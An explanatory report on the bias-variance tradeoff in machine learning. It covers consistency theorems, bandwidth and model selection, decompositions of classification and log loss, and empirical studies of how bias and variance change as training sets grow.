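A learner is universally consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible level whatever the distribution of the data. Charles Stone published the first universal consistency theorem in 1977, for nearest-neighbour averages. Tibshirani and Wasserman state that the number of neighbours $k$ must grow without limit while the fraction $k/n$ goes to zero. For a kernel smoother, the bandwidth $h$ must go to zero while $nh^d$ grows without limit. The outcomes need only have a finite mean square.

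Both halves of each condition are necessary. Using a shrinking fraction of the data as neighbours keeps them close to the point being predicted, which removes bias, and using a growing number of them averages out the noise. The one-nearest-neighbour learner meets only the first requirement, so its bias vanishes but each prediction copies the noise of a single outcome. Its variance therefore tends to $\sigma^2$ and its total error to $2\sigma^2$.

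The theorem describes what happens eventually for each distribution, but it gives no sample size large enough for all of them. For any *n*, we can divide the range of $x$ into $100n$ equal cells and toss a coin to set the target in each cell to +1 or −1, with no noise. A training set of *n* examples reaches at most 1% of the cells. In the others, no learner can do better on average than predicting zero, which has a squared error of 1. The expected error is therefore at least 0.99, so for any learner, some arrangement of targets must give an error at least that large. A universally consistent learner would eventually learn that arrangement, but a larger *n* allows a finer and equally difficult one.

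Any guarantee of how fast the error falls therefore needs an assumption that rules out such targets. In the kernel calculation, that assumption was the bound on curvature. Stronger assumptions can give faster rates but make the results less general. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that some variants of the kernel smoother, which exploit extra smoothness in the target, are not universally consistent.

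### Letting the data set the flexibility

The formula for the best bandwidth contains $a$ and $b$, which depend on the unknown curve and noise. Training error is no help in choosing $h$, because a small enough window always makes it zero.

Cross-validation avoids this by testing on examples that the learner has not used. In the version with ten groups, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the examples at random into ten groups.
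2. For a given bandwidth, train on nine groups and measure the error on the tenth.
3. Repeat until each group has served once as the test group, and average the ten errors.
4. Do the same for other bandwidths and choose the one with the lowest average.

The procedure estimates total error, so nobody has to measure bias and variance separately. With more data, the averages become precise enough to show when a narrower window captures a real pattern, and the chosen bandwidth shrinks. Training on nine tenths of the data barely affects the choice. With one input, the best bandwidth for that share is about 2% wider than the best one for the full data set.

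Cross-validation can also choose between model classes. In the earlier example, the choice between the line and the quadratic hardly matters with 100 examples, but cross-validation would select the quadratic almost every time with 10,000. A learner that includes this step can switch to the more flexible model as data grows, without anyone calculating the crossover point.

Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed, uses a penalty instead of held-out examples. It arranges model classes from simple to flexible and selects the one with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. The penalty comes from a bound such as one that Neal quotes for classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in a class satisfies

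$$\text{error rate} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2en/v) + 8\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and $e$ is about 2.718.

For two classes with VC dimensions of 10 and 100, and with $\delta$ set to 0.05, the penalties are 0.73 and 1.80 at 1,000 examples. The larger class can't have the smaller error bound, because the penalties differ by more than 1 and no error rate exceeds 1. With a million examples, the penalties are 0.033 and 0.094, so the larger class has the smaller bound if it lowers the training error rate by more than about six percentage points. The penalties are severe because the bound has to hold for every distribution. Cross-validation measures performance on the actual problem and would often favor the larger class with far fewer examples.

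Developers can also use a rule to set a learner's flexibility according to the amount of data, as they do when they increase a language model's size along with its training text.

### Where bias and approximation error come apart

In a loose version of the argument, more data removes the estimation error, and the bias left over is the approximation error of the model class. Brown and Ali list more than a dozen publications that equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error, or come close to it. Equating them works for the straight line, but for other learners the bias can be larger or smaller than the approximation error.

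A well-tuned kernel smoother has more bias than approximation error. With suitable training examples it could closely match any smooth curve, so its approximation error is near zero. Yet with ten inputs, bias makes up 71% of its excess error. In Brown and Ali's terms, almost all of this bias is estimation bias, the gap between the average predictor and the best one in the class.

A regression stump, which has a single threshold, can have a squared bias smaller than its approximation error. Suppose the target is $f^*(x) = x$, with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1. The best stump splits at 0.5 and predicts 0.25 and 0.75, for an approximation error of 1/48. With a small training set, the fitted threshold varies. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and that each side predicts its true mean. The average predictor then equals the target over that middle range, and the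 squared bias is 1/96.

As data accumulate, the thresholds gather around 0.5 and the average predictor approaches the best stump. Squared bias doubles from 1/96 to 1/48, while variance falls from 1/64 to zero. The excess error falls from 0.026 to 0.021, and bias's share of it rises from 40% to 100%. Bias still comes to dominate, as expected from the fixed-class argument, but its share grows partly because the bias itself increases.

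Variance also differs from estimation error. At the smaller sample size in this example, the variance is three times the estimation error, because the negative estimation bias offsets most of the variance. Brown and Ali also show that if a learner fails to find the best fit to its training data, the resulting optimisation error counts as variance.

In their experiment with deep regression trees, bias reached zero but approximation error did not, partly because the training sets were small. They trained 1,000 trees, each on 100 noisy examples from the curve $x + 5\sin 2x$, and took the best of these trees as the best in the class. A deep tree with hundreds of leaves could follow the curve closely, but no training set of 100 examples produced one. More examples would reduce the approximation error for deep trees, whereas no amount of data would give a stump a third price level.

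## Does the argument carry over to classification?

The argument carries over only in part. A classifier predicts a label instead of a number, and its error is usually measured by zero-one loss, the share of examples it labels wrongly. More data still makes the predictions more stable, but if a learner's typical label for an input is wrong, the learner chooses that label more often and its error on that input rises.

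### Why zero-one loss has no agreed decomposition

Under squared error, variance measures both how much the predictions scatter and how much that scatter adds to the error. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, points out that these two quantities can differ under other loss functions, and that bias has a similar double role. Researchers who extended the terms to classification kept different properties of the originals, so their definitions conflict.

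No definition of bias and variance for classification could keep all the properties. Suppose the estate agent wants to predict whether a flat will sell within a month, and the learner predicts "yes" after 42% of training sets and "no" after 58%. Its error rate is 0.58 if the right label is "yes" and 0.42 if it is "no". Variance should depend only on the predictions, so it must be the same in both cases. If error is the sum of bias and variance, bias must then differ by 0.16 between the two cases. But if bias is the loss of the typical prediction, which here is "no", it is 1 when the right label is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", a difference of 1.

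### Two definitions

Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, objected that earlier definitions could make variance negative. Their own definition compares probabilities instead of labels. Let $t$ be the probability that the true label at $x$ is yes, and $c$ the share of training sets after which the learner predicts yes. The error rate is then

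$$t(1-c) + (1-t)c = \underbrace{t(1-t)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(t-c)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{c(1-c)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

If the input fully determines the label, there is no noise. If the learner picks the right label with probability $p$, squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and variance is $p(1-p)$, which add up to the error rate, $1-p$.

The drawback is that even the best possible classifier can have bias, which James and Domingos both object to. Suppose 70% of flats with certain features sell within a month. The best classifier always predicts that such a flat will sell within a month, and it is wrong 30% of the time. The formula splits this error into noise of 0.21 and squared bias of 0.09. The classifier has no variance, so its bias share is 100%.

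Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, starts from the main prediction, the label that the learner chooses most often across training sets. Bias $B$ is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best label and 0 otherwise. Variance $V$ is the share of training sets after which the learner departs from its main prediction. With two labels and no noise, the error rate is

$$B + (1-2B)\,V.$$

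The expected error on an input equals $V$ where the main prediction is right and $1-V$ where it is wrong. Variance is never negative, but it reduces the error where the main prediction is wrong, because with two classes any prediction that differs from the wrong label is correct.

Because the formula multiplies $B$ by $V$, average bias and average variance over a test set don't determine the error rate. We also need to know which inputs the variance falls on. For this reason, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of errors in AI models, reports bias and variance for zero-one loss but not their ratio.

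With more than two labels, a classifier that departs from its usual wrong label may choose another wrong one. In an example from James, three labels have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and two classifiers each choose the 40% label half the time. The rest of the time, the first mostly chooses the 50% label and has an error rate of 59%, while the second mostly chooses the 10% label and has an error rate of 71%. Always choosing the 40% label would give an error rate of 60%, so the same amount of variance lowers the error by one point for the first classifier and raises it by 11 for the second.

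### An input on which more data makes the prediction worse

Suppose a flat is certain to sell within a month. A learner estimates the probability that it will, and predicts yes if the estimate is above one half. Suppose also that, over training sets of $n$ flats, the estimate averages 0.48 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt n$. A learner that ignored the inputs would produce such estimates in a market where 48% of flats sell within a month, because its estimate would be the share of flats in its training set that sold that quickly.

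The prediction is right only when the estimate is more than 0.02 above its average, which is $0.04\sqrt n$ standard deviations. If the estimates are roughly normal, this happens with probability $p = 1 - \Phi(0.04\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table uses Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions.

| Training examples | Chance of the right label | Error rate | Squared bias | Variance |
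|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 0.579 | 0.336 | 0.244 |
| 100 | 34% | 0.655 | 0.430 | 0.226 |
| 400 | 21% | 0.788 | 0.621 | 0.167 |
| 2,500 | 2% | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.022 |

The learner is often right by luck with 25 examples but almost never right with 2,500, even though the mean squared error of its probability estimates falls slightly, from 0.2804 to 0.2705.

The measured squared bias almost triples, although the average estimate stays at 0.48 throughout, because squared bias depends on how often the learner picks each label. Between 25 and 2,500 examples, squared bias rises by 0.619 and variance falls by only 0.221, so the error grows by 0.398.

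Under Domingos's definition, bias on this flat is 1 at every sample size. Variance subtracts from the error here, so as variance falls from 0.42 to 0.02, the error rises by the same amount.

Variance often helps in this way in practice. Domingos trained decision trees of varying depth on 100 bootstrap samples from each of 30 data sets. He found that variance on wrongly predicted examples typically offset a large fraction of the harm that variance did on the rest, and suggested that high-variance learners may therefore suit classification better than regression.

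### How bias and variance interact

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, derives the general form of this calculation for two labels. Let $m$ be the average estimated probability of the better label and $s$ the standard deviation of that estimate. If the estimates are roughly normal, the chance of choosing the better label is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \tfrac12}{s}\right).$$

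Squared error adds a bias term to a variance term, but here the distance of $m$ from one half is divided by the spread $s$. Reducing $s$ therefore moves the chance towards 1 if $m$ is above one half and towards 0 if $m$ is below it, however far $m$ is from the true probability. Choosing the worse label adds $|2f-1|$ to the error rate, where $f$ is the true probability of the better label, so mistakes add little error where the labels are almost equally likely.

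Bias can therefore come to dominate more abruptly than under squared error. Suppose the average estimate for the right label is 0.48 on 10% of inputs and 0.52 on the other 90%, with the same spread as before and no noise. Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions then give the following.

| Training examples | Error rate | Squared bias | Variance | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43.7% | 0.193 | 0.244 | 44% |
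| 400 | 26.9% | 0.103 | 0.167 | 38% |
| 2,500 | 11.8% | 0.096 | 0.022 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.100 | 0.00003 | over 99.9% |

Between 2,500 and 10,000 examples, the variance of the probability estimates falls by a factor of four and that of the labels by a factor of about 700. The error rate levels off at 10%, the share of inputs on which the learner tends to predict the wrong class. More data lowers the overall error rate because these inputs are outnumbered by those on which it tends to predict the right class.

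On a real test set the change would be more gradual. The average estimate would vary across inputs and would be very close to one half for some of them. The predicted labels of those inputs would remain unstable until the training set was much larger. If the averages were spread evenly around one half, label variance would fall only as $1/\sqrt n$.

The 10% limit also assumes that the averages stay fixed. If the learner becomes more flexible as data grows, an average can rise from below one half to above it, and more data then improves the prediction on that input.

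### The right label from a badly biased probability

A learner can badly underestimate the probability of the right label and still choose it, as long as the estimate stays above one half. Friedman showed this in a simulation of nearest neighbours with 20 inputs, where the label depended only on whether the first input was above one half. As the training set grew from 100 to 12,800 examples, the mean squared error of the probability estimates only halved, from 0.165 to 0.083, while the error rate fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. At 12,800 examples, the best number of neighbours was 17 for estimating probabilities but 7,953 for choosing labels.

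Averaging over so many neighbours pulls every estimate towards the overall share of each label. Both labels were equally common, so the estimates moved towards one half but rarely crossed it. When Friedman made one label three times as common as the other, the estimates moved towards 0.75, and many inputs with the rarer label ended up on the wrong side of one half. The error rate at 12,800 examples was then 10.5%. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate before choosing a label reduced it to 1.6%.

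Friedman used the same reasoning to explain why naive Bayes often classifies well. This learner treats the inputs as independent within each class and multiplies the evidence from each. Suppose one fact about a flat favours a quick sale by 3 to 1, and the records contain that fact three times under different names. Naive Bayes calculates odds of 27 to 1, a probability of 96% instead of 75%, but the label is still right. If another fact favours a slow sale by 10 to 1, the true odds are 10 to 3 for a slow sale, but naive Bayes calculates 27 to 10 for a quick one and gives the wrong label, which more data won't correct.

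Friedman concluded that low variance matters more than low bias in classification, which seems to conflict with Domingos's tolerance for variance. Friedman's conclusion applies where the typical label is already right, which is not always the case in real data sets. When Domingos increased the number of neighbours from 1 to 21 on the 30 data sets, bias rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points and variance fell by only 0.8. He suggested that the larger neighbourhoods had pushed most estimates to the wrong side of one half.

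### How much the definition matters

James applied several definitions of bias and variance, including Leo Breiman's and his own, to the same simulated classifiers. In one simulation with 26 classes and 10 training examples per class, a decision tree had an error rate of 33.5%, of which 23.1 points were unavoidable. Breiman's definition counts all the avoidable error at an input as bias if the typical label is wrong and as variance if it is right. James's definition measures how much bias and variance each change the error rate.

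| Definition | Noise | Bias | Variance | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Kong | included in bias | 32.2 | 1.3 | 96% |
| James | 23.1 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 21% |
| Breiman | 23.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 15% |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 14.9 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 10% |

The bias share of one learner on one problem ranges from 10% to 96% depending on how bias is defined, so shares from studies that use different definitions are not comparable. Much of the gap comes from how noise is treated. Many researchers assume that their data has no noise, so any noise counts as bias. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* uses "bias" to mean bias and noise combined. James warns that this practice could lead someone to choose a more flexible classifier when a simpler one would do better. He instead estimates the noise from how often neighbouring examples have different labels.

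### Log loss has an additive decomposition

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the actual label. Heskes (1998), in *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators*, derived an additive decomposition for it. Let $t_i$ be the true probability of label $i$ and $q_{D,i}$ the predicted probability after training on $D$. The central prediction is the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to add up to 1:

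$$\bar q_i = \frac1Z \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_{D,i}]\big).$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all labels. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_{D,i}] = \log \bar q_i + \log Z$, so the expected log loss is

$$-\sum_i t_i\,\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_{D,i}] = -\sum_i t_i \log \bar q_i - \log Z.$$

The sum on the right equals the noise plus the divergence of the central prediction from the truth. The term $-\log Z$ does not depend on the true label, and it equals the average divergence of the individual predictions from the central one. Therefore

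$$\text{expected log loss} = \underbrace{-\sum_i t_i \log t_i}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,q_D)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For example, suppose the right label is certain, and the learner gives it a probability of 0.9 with half of the training sets and 0.5 with the other half. The central prediction is 0.75. With natural logarithms, the bias is $-\log 0.75 = 0.288$ and the variance is 0.112. Apart from rounding, they add up to the expected log loss of 0.399. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) uses this decomposition, with a known label and no noise term, and estimates both parts from 20 training sets at each data size.

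Log loss behaves much like squared error on the flat where the estimate averages 0.48. As long as the estimates stay away from 0 and 1, the variance is about $0.5/n$ and the bias tends to $-\log 0.48$, or about 0.73. As the number of examples grows from 25 to 2,500, expected log loss falls from about 0.76 to 0.73 while the error rate rises from 58% to 98%, so a falling log loss does not guarantee more accurate labels.

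### Which losses allow a clean split?

Squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a strictly convex function $A$, and for a target $t$ and a prediction $y$ the loss is

$$A(t) - A(y) - A'(y)\,(t-y).$$

A Bregman divergence is the gap at $t$ between the curve $A$ and its tangent at $y$. Choosing $A(y) = y^2$ gives the squared error, $(t-y)^2$. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, derives noise, bias and variance terms for all Bregman divergences. The derivation inserts first the best prediction and then the central one, as Geman and colleagues did for squared error.

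*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood et al., 2023) described the exact conditions for an additive split as an open question. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) settles which losses can have one. Heskes calls a split clean if its terms add up to the expected loss, the noise depends only on the labels, the variance depends only on the predictions, and the bias is the loss between a central label and a central prediction.

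His theorem covers continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label. Such a loss can have a clean split only if it is a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of variables. The converse needs extra conditions, because some transformed divergences lose their clean split when the predictions are probabilities that must add up to 1.

Among losses that treat the label and the prediction symmetrically, only squared distance has a clean split, again up to a change of variables. Heskes concludes that neither absolute error nor zero-one loss has one. For zero-one loss, the example of the learner that predicts yes after 42% of training sets is enough to show this, without assuming continuity. Heskes also notes that Bregman divergences are sensitive to outliers, so losses that limit the influence of extreme errors have no clean split either.

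## What happened when bias and variance were measured on growing data sets?

Measurements on classifiers broadly agree with the prediction. Variance usually fell as training sets grew, and bias made up a growing share of the error. But these studies count noise as bias, and noise alone can make that share rise.

Brain and Webb (2002) tested this most directly in *The Need for Low Bias Algorithms in Classification Learning*. They noted that most research on large data sets was only about making existing learners faster. Researchers had developed those learners on hundreds or thousands of examples, where variance is a serious problem, so the learners might control variance better than bias, and running them faster on a million examples would not change that.

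They hypothesized that variance would fall as the training set grew, and that it would become a smaller part of the error because it would fall by a larger proportion than bias. They did not predict whether bias itself would rise or fall. In a preliminary study in 1999, variance had fallen as expected but there was "no clear effect" on bias, according to the abstract reproduced by Webb in *Bias and variance*.

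### Five learners on seven data sets

Brain and Webb chose five learners that differ in how strongly they control variance. One was naive Bayes, which has low variance and strong assumptions. The other four used C4.5, a standard decision-tree program:

- C4.5 with its default settings, which include pruning
- C4.5 without pruning
- C4.5 without pruning and with leaves that may contain a single example
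- MultiBoost, an ensemble of C4.5 trees that earlier work had found to reduce both bias and variance.

The seven data sets came from the UCI repository, a public collection. The smallest was Adult, with 48,842 census records, and the largest was waveform, with 1.6 million simulated examples. Brain and Webb split each data set into three parts and tested on each part in turn, drawing the training set from the other two. They repeated this ten times, so every example received ten predictions. Training-set sizes doubled from 32 up to the largest power of two that fit within two thirds of the data, which was 16,384 for Adult and 1,048,576 for waveform.

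Variance generally fell for all five learners, even for the unpruned trees with single-example leaves, which do very little to control variance. The one exception was naive Bayes on the Census Income data, where variance rose substantially.

Bias also tended to fall for the four tree-based learners on all seven data sets. One would expect this of trees that grow with the data, as Catlett's did. For naive Bayes, bias rose on six of the seven. The exception was waveform, where the error of naive Bayes jumped at 32,768 examples for reasons Brain and Webb could not find. The rise in bias does not necessarily mean that naive Bayes's probability estimates got worse, because under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, variance becomes bias wherever a learner settles on a wrong label.

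To test the second part of the hypothesis, Brain and Webb compared bias as a proportion of total error at the smallest and largest training-set sizes. Across five learners and seven data sets, the proportion rose in 28 of the 35 comparisons and fell in the other seven. If rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, the probability of 28 or more rises would be 0.0003.

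Brain and Webb also compared default C4.5 with its three variants at every training-set size. Bias and variance moved in opposite directions in 190 of the 258 comparisons and together in 59. On average, the variants changed variance by 0.0221 but bias by only 0.0101. They took this as a sign that most of the mechanisms in standard learners control variance, because the learners were developed on small data sets. However, two of the three variants only loosen restrictions on tree size, which one would expect to affect mostly variance. They suggest diagonal boundaries as a way to reduce bias, and a variant that could draw them might have given a different result.

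### How much the 35 comparisons can support

The 35 comparisons are not independent, because five learners share each data set and four of the five are built on the same tree program. If the proportion always changed in the same direction for all five learners on a data set, there would in effect be only seven comparisons, and the probability of six rises out of seven by chance would be about 0.06. Comparing only the smallest and largest sizes also doesn't show whether the proportion rose steadily or mostly at the beginning.

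The training sets also overlapped more as they grew. Two training sets of 32 examples from Adult would share almost no examples. At the largest size, even if Brain and Webb drew a new three-way split at each repetition, two training sets would share about a third of their examples for Adult and two thirds for Census Income and waveform. As in Geman and colleagues' digit experiment, this overlap makes the measured variance too low and the measured bias too high by the same amount, because the two must add up to the error.

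To gauge the size of this effect, suppose the prediction is an average of the training outcomes, and true squared bias and variance are equal at both training set sizes. If the training sets don't overlap, the measured bias share is 50%. If they share two thirds of their examples, two thirds of the variance is counted as bias, and the measured share is 83%. Classifiers won't follow this calculation exactly, but the overlap favours the hypothesis. Webb reports that later experiments, which had more control over the data distribution, showed that the type of distribution can greatly affect the results.

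Having only ten predictions per example matters less. Kohavi and Wolpert showed that estimates based on simple frequencies are themselves biased, and gave a correction. If the ten predictions are independent, the uncorrected formula counts on average a tenth of the variance as bias. It does so at every training-set size, so it cannot create a trend.

In *Learning from the Past with Experiment Databases* (2008), Vanschoren, Pfahringer and Holmes later checked Brain and Webb's claim on far more data sets. Their database contained about 500,000 experiments with 54 learners and 86 data sets. They took several learners with very different amounts of bias and variance and averaged each one's results over data sets of similar size. The proportion of error due to bias varied widely on small data sets but rose steadily on larger ones for every learner. Above 50,000 examples, bias was the most important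 component of error for all of them.

This evidence covers more problems but is less direct, because it compares different data sets instead of one data set as it grows. A large set of census records may also differ from a small set of medical records in noise or number of inputs, and either difference could affect bias's share of the error.

### Why noise raises the measured bias share

Brain and Webb divide error into only bias and variance, so they count noise as bias, as *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* does. In *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss*, Domingos (2000) published software for estimating these components that also assumes zero noise.

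Under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, all of the noise ends up in the measured bias. As before, let $t$ be the probability that the label at $x$ is yes, and $c$ the share of training sets after which the learner predicts yes. Someone who treats the recorded label as the truth measures a squared bias of $(1-c)^2$ if that label is yes and $c^2$ if it is no. The average is

$$t(1-c)^2 + (1-t)c^2 = \underbrace{t(1-t)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(t-c)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

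The variance, $c(1-c)$, does not depend on the label and stays the same.

Suppose the noise is 0.15, and that squared bias and variance both fall from 0.04 to 0.01 as the training set grows. If noise is excluded, the bias share is 50% at both sizes. If noise is counted as bias, the share rises from 83% to 94%, because the noise stays constant while squared bias and variance shrink. For a learner that approaches the best possible classifier on noisy data, the measured share would tend to 100%.

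Noise does not affect Brain and Webb's finding that bias fell for tree-based learners. It is the same at every training-set size, so a fall in the sum of noise and squared bias must come from squared bias. The 28 rises show that variance became a smaller part of total error, but not that bias came to dominate the part that a better learner could remove.

### From naive Bayes to weaker assumptions

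Naive Bayes and C4.5 differ in many ways besides bias and variance. *Learning by extrapolation from marginal to full-multivariate probability distributions* (Webb, Boughton and colleagues, 2011) avoids this problem by using a family of learners, averaged *n*-dependence estimators (AnDE), in which one setting controls the strength of the assumptions. This report calls that setting $j$ because $n$ already stands for the number of training examples.

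Naive Bayes assumes that the inputs are independent within each class. AnDE chooses $j$ of the inputs and assumes only that the others are independent among examples with the same class and the same values of those $j$ inputs. It does this for every possible choice of $j$ inputs and averages the results. With $a$ inputs in total, its estimate of the probability of class $y$ together with inputs $x$ is

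$$\hat P(y, x) = \frac{1}{\binom{a}{j}} \sum_{s} \hat P(y, x_s) \prod_{i=1}^{a} \hat P(x_i \mid y, x_s),$$

where $s$ runs over the choices and $x_s$ stands for the values of the chosen inputs. The learner predicts the class with the highest estimate. Setting $j$ to 0 gives naive Bayes, 1 gives a learner called AODE, and 2 gives A2DE. If $j$ equals the total number of inputs, the learner simply counts how often each class occurs with each complete combination of inputs. It then makes no independence assumption, and its error approaches the lowest possible level as data accumulate.

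Learners that make weaker assumptions have fewer examples for each estimate. Webb and colleagues divided every numeric input into three bins with equal numbers of examples. If a class has 900 training examples and the inputs are unrelated, naive Bayes estimates each conditional frequency from all 900, AODE from about 300, and A2DE from about 100. Using fewer examples increases variance, but averaging over the choices of inputs removes some of the increase.

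They tested these learners on 62 data sets, running two-fold cross-validation 50 times on each. A2DE had lower bias than naive Bayes on 49 data sets and higher bias on 11. Its variance was higher on 47 and lower on 15. Compared with AODE, A2DE had lower bias on 47 data sets and higher variance on 42.

Weaker assumptions do not always increase variance. On a vowel-recognition task, A2DE reduced bias from 0.331 to 0.119 and variance from 0.227 to 0.145. Variance likely fell because naive Bayes fit the data poorly, leaving many examples so close to a tie between classes that small changes in the training set could change their predicted labels.

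A2DE had a lower error rate than naive Bayes on 42 data sets and a higher one on 19. Its lead over AODE was smaller, at 33 to 27. Webb and colleagues caution that such counts depend on the mix of data sets as much as on the merits of the learners. A collection with more small data sets would have favoured naive Bayes.

### The ranking reverses as data grows

Webb and colleagues trained naive Bayes, AODE, A2DE and A3DE (with $j = 3$) on samples from a single data set, Adult, doubling the sample size from 23 examples up to 47,104. They ran 50 repetitions at each size, with 1,000 test examples. At the smallest size, naive Bayes had the lowest error rate, and error increased with $j$. At the largest size, the order was reversed. The experiment did not split error into bias and variance, but the result is what one would expect if low variance matters most on small training sets and low bias on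 large ones.

Similarly, on all ten of the largest of the 62 data sets, each with more than 8,000 examples, A2DE had a lower error rate than AODE, and AODE had a lower one than naive Bayes. Webb and colleagues also tested a version of AODE that learns how much weight to give each choice of input. This version has more bias than A2DE but less variance. It beat A2DE on 31 data sets and lost on 30, but its losses included all ten of the largest.

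Random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, had even lower bias. Across all 62 data sets, A2DE beat a forest of 100 trees on 36 and lost on 23. Among the ten largest, the forest beat A2DE on eight and drew on one, and it beat AODE and naive Bayes on all ten.

The table averages the results that Webb and colleagues list for each data set. Noise counts as bias throughout.

| Learner | All 62: error rate | All 62: measured bias share | Ten largest: measured bias | Ten largest: variance | Ten largest: error rate | Ten largest: measured bias share |
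|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 24.4% | 81% | 0.243 | 0.012 | 25.4% | 95% |
| AODE | 22.1% | 77% | 0.191 | 0.012 | 20.4% | 94% |
| A2DE | 21.8% | 75% | 0.174 | 0.015 | 18.9% | 92% |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 21.5% | 71% | 0.141 | 0.025 | 16.6% | 85% |

On the largest data sets, the forest had about twice the variance of naive Bayes. The extra variance added only 0.013 to its error, while its bias was 0.101 lower.

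Adult was the only large data set on which A2DE beat the forest, with an error rate of 16.8% against 17.5%. The forest had lower bias (0.142 against 0.158) but higher variance (0.033 against 0.011). So with about 24,000 training examples, the difference in variance still outweighed the difference in bias between these two learners.

### When the simple assumption is true

The LED data set contains simulated digits on a display, with random errors in 10% of the input values. The errors are independent within each digit, so naive Bayes makes a correct assumption. The more flexible members of the family should therefore do slightly worse, by a margin that shrinks as the training data grows.

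| Training examples | Naive Bayes | AODE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26.27% | 26.39% | 26.67% |
| 1,000 | 26.03% | 26.01% | 26.03% |
| 2,000 | 25.97% | 25.98% | 26.03% |

At 500 examples, naive Bayes beat A2DE by 0.4 percentage points, mostly because of lower variance. For each of the two larger sizes, Webb and colleagues generated ten new data sets, and the differences between learners were far smaller than the variation from one data set to another.

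A measured bias share can also be misleading. With 500 examples, naive Bayes had a measured bias of 0.226 and a variance of 0.037, so bias appeared to make up 86% of its error. But the naive Bayes assumption was correct for these data, so nearly all of that measured bias must be noise. Quadrupling the training set reduced the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

Measured bias is noise plus squared bias, and squared bias can't be negative, so the noise in a data set is no larger than the lowest measured bias of any learner on it. Webb and colleagues tested nine learners on each data set. Apart from estimation errors, the last column below gives a lower bound on naive Bayes's squared bias.

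| Data set | Naive Bayes: measured bias | Lowest measured bias of nine learners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.002 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.001 |
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.038 |
| Connect-4 | 0.265 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| Census Income | 0.236 | 0.043 | 0.193 |

On Connect-4, a set of board-game positions, at least half of naive Bayes's measured bias is avoidable error caused by the learner. On Census Income, the share is more than four fifths. Variance was only 0.015 on Connect-4 and 0.003 on Census Income, so bias dominates the avoidable error of naive Bayes on these two large data sets.

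The spam result probably has more to do with how Webb and colleagues prepared the data. Most words are absent from most e-mails, so dividing word frequencies into three bins may have discarded nearly everything that distinguishes spam. No learner could recover that information, so the resulting error would count as noise for all nine.

### A noisy problem where variance mattered most

Several thousand examples are not always enough for bias to dominate. In the CoIL Challenge 2000, a data-mining contest, entrants used the records of 5,822 insurance customers to predict who would hold a caravan policy. Van der Putten and van Someren (2004) concluded in *A Bias-Variance Analysis of a Real World Learning Problem* that variance was the key component of the entries' error. Entrants reduced variance by discarding inputs and using simple learners such as naive Bayes, but often increased it by adding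 constructed inputs, using more complex learners and tuning them extensively.

Only about 6% of the customers held the policy, so the training set contained fewer than 350 positive examples. The data were also noisy. The scarcity of positive examples and the noise both raise the variance at a given training-set size, so it takes more data before bias becomes the larger part of the error, as expected from the general argument.

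### Predicting final error from a small sample

If bias stays fairly stable while variance shrinks, estimates from a small sample should help predict how well a learner will do with more data. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* tested this idea for industrial inspection, where experts must label images by hand and want to know early whether the effort will be worthwhile.

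The experiment used ten learners and 14 data sets from images of printed CDs, eggs and artificial patterns. The researchers estimated bias, variance and total error from the first 100 examples, the first 200, and so on up to 1,000, and again from each full data set, which had between 1,534 and 13,000 examples. They fitted straight lines to predict the final values from the early ones.

With 100 examples, the lines predicted poorly, explaining only 31–32% of the differences in final values. Early estimates of variance were mostly well above the final values, while early estimates of bias were about equally likely to be too high or too low. More data therefore tended to reduce variance but had no consistent effect on bias. With 1,000 examples, the lines explained 94% of the differences in final bias and in final total error.

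Part of this success comes from the design. The early examples were also part of the full data set, and six of the 14 data sets had only 1,534 examples each, so training on 1,000 examples used about two thirds of the data in those six.

The researchers also tested the fitted lines on seven data sets they had not used to build them. Predicting bias and variance separately and adding the results was generally more accurate than predicting the total error directly. The exception was a small data set on contraceptive choice, where error rates were higher than any in the original experiment. The method worked about as well for five new learners.

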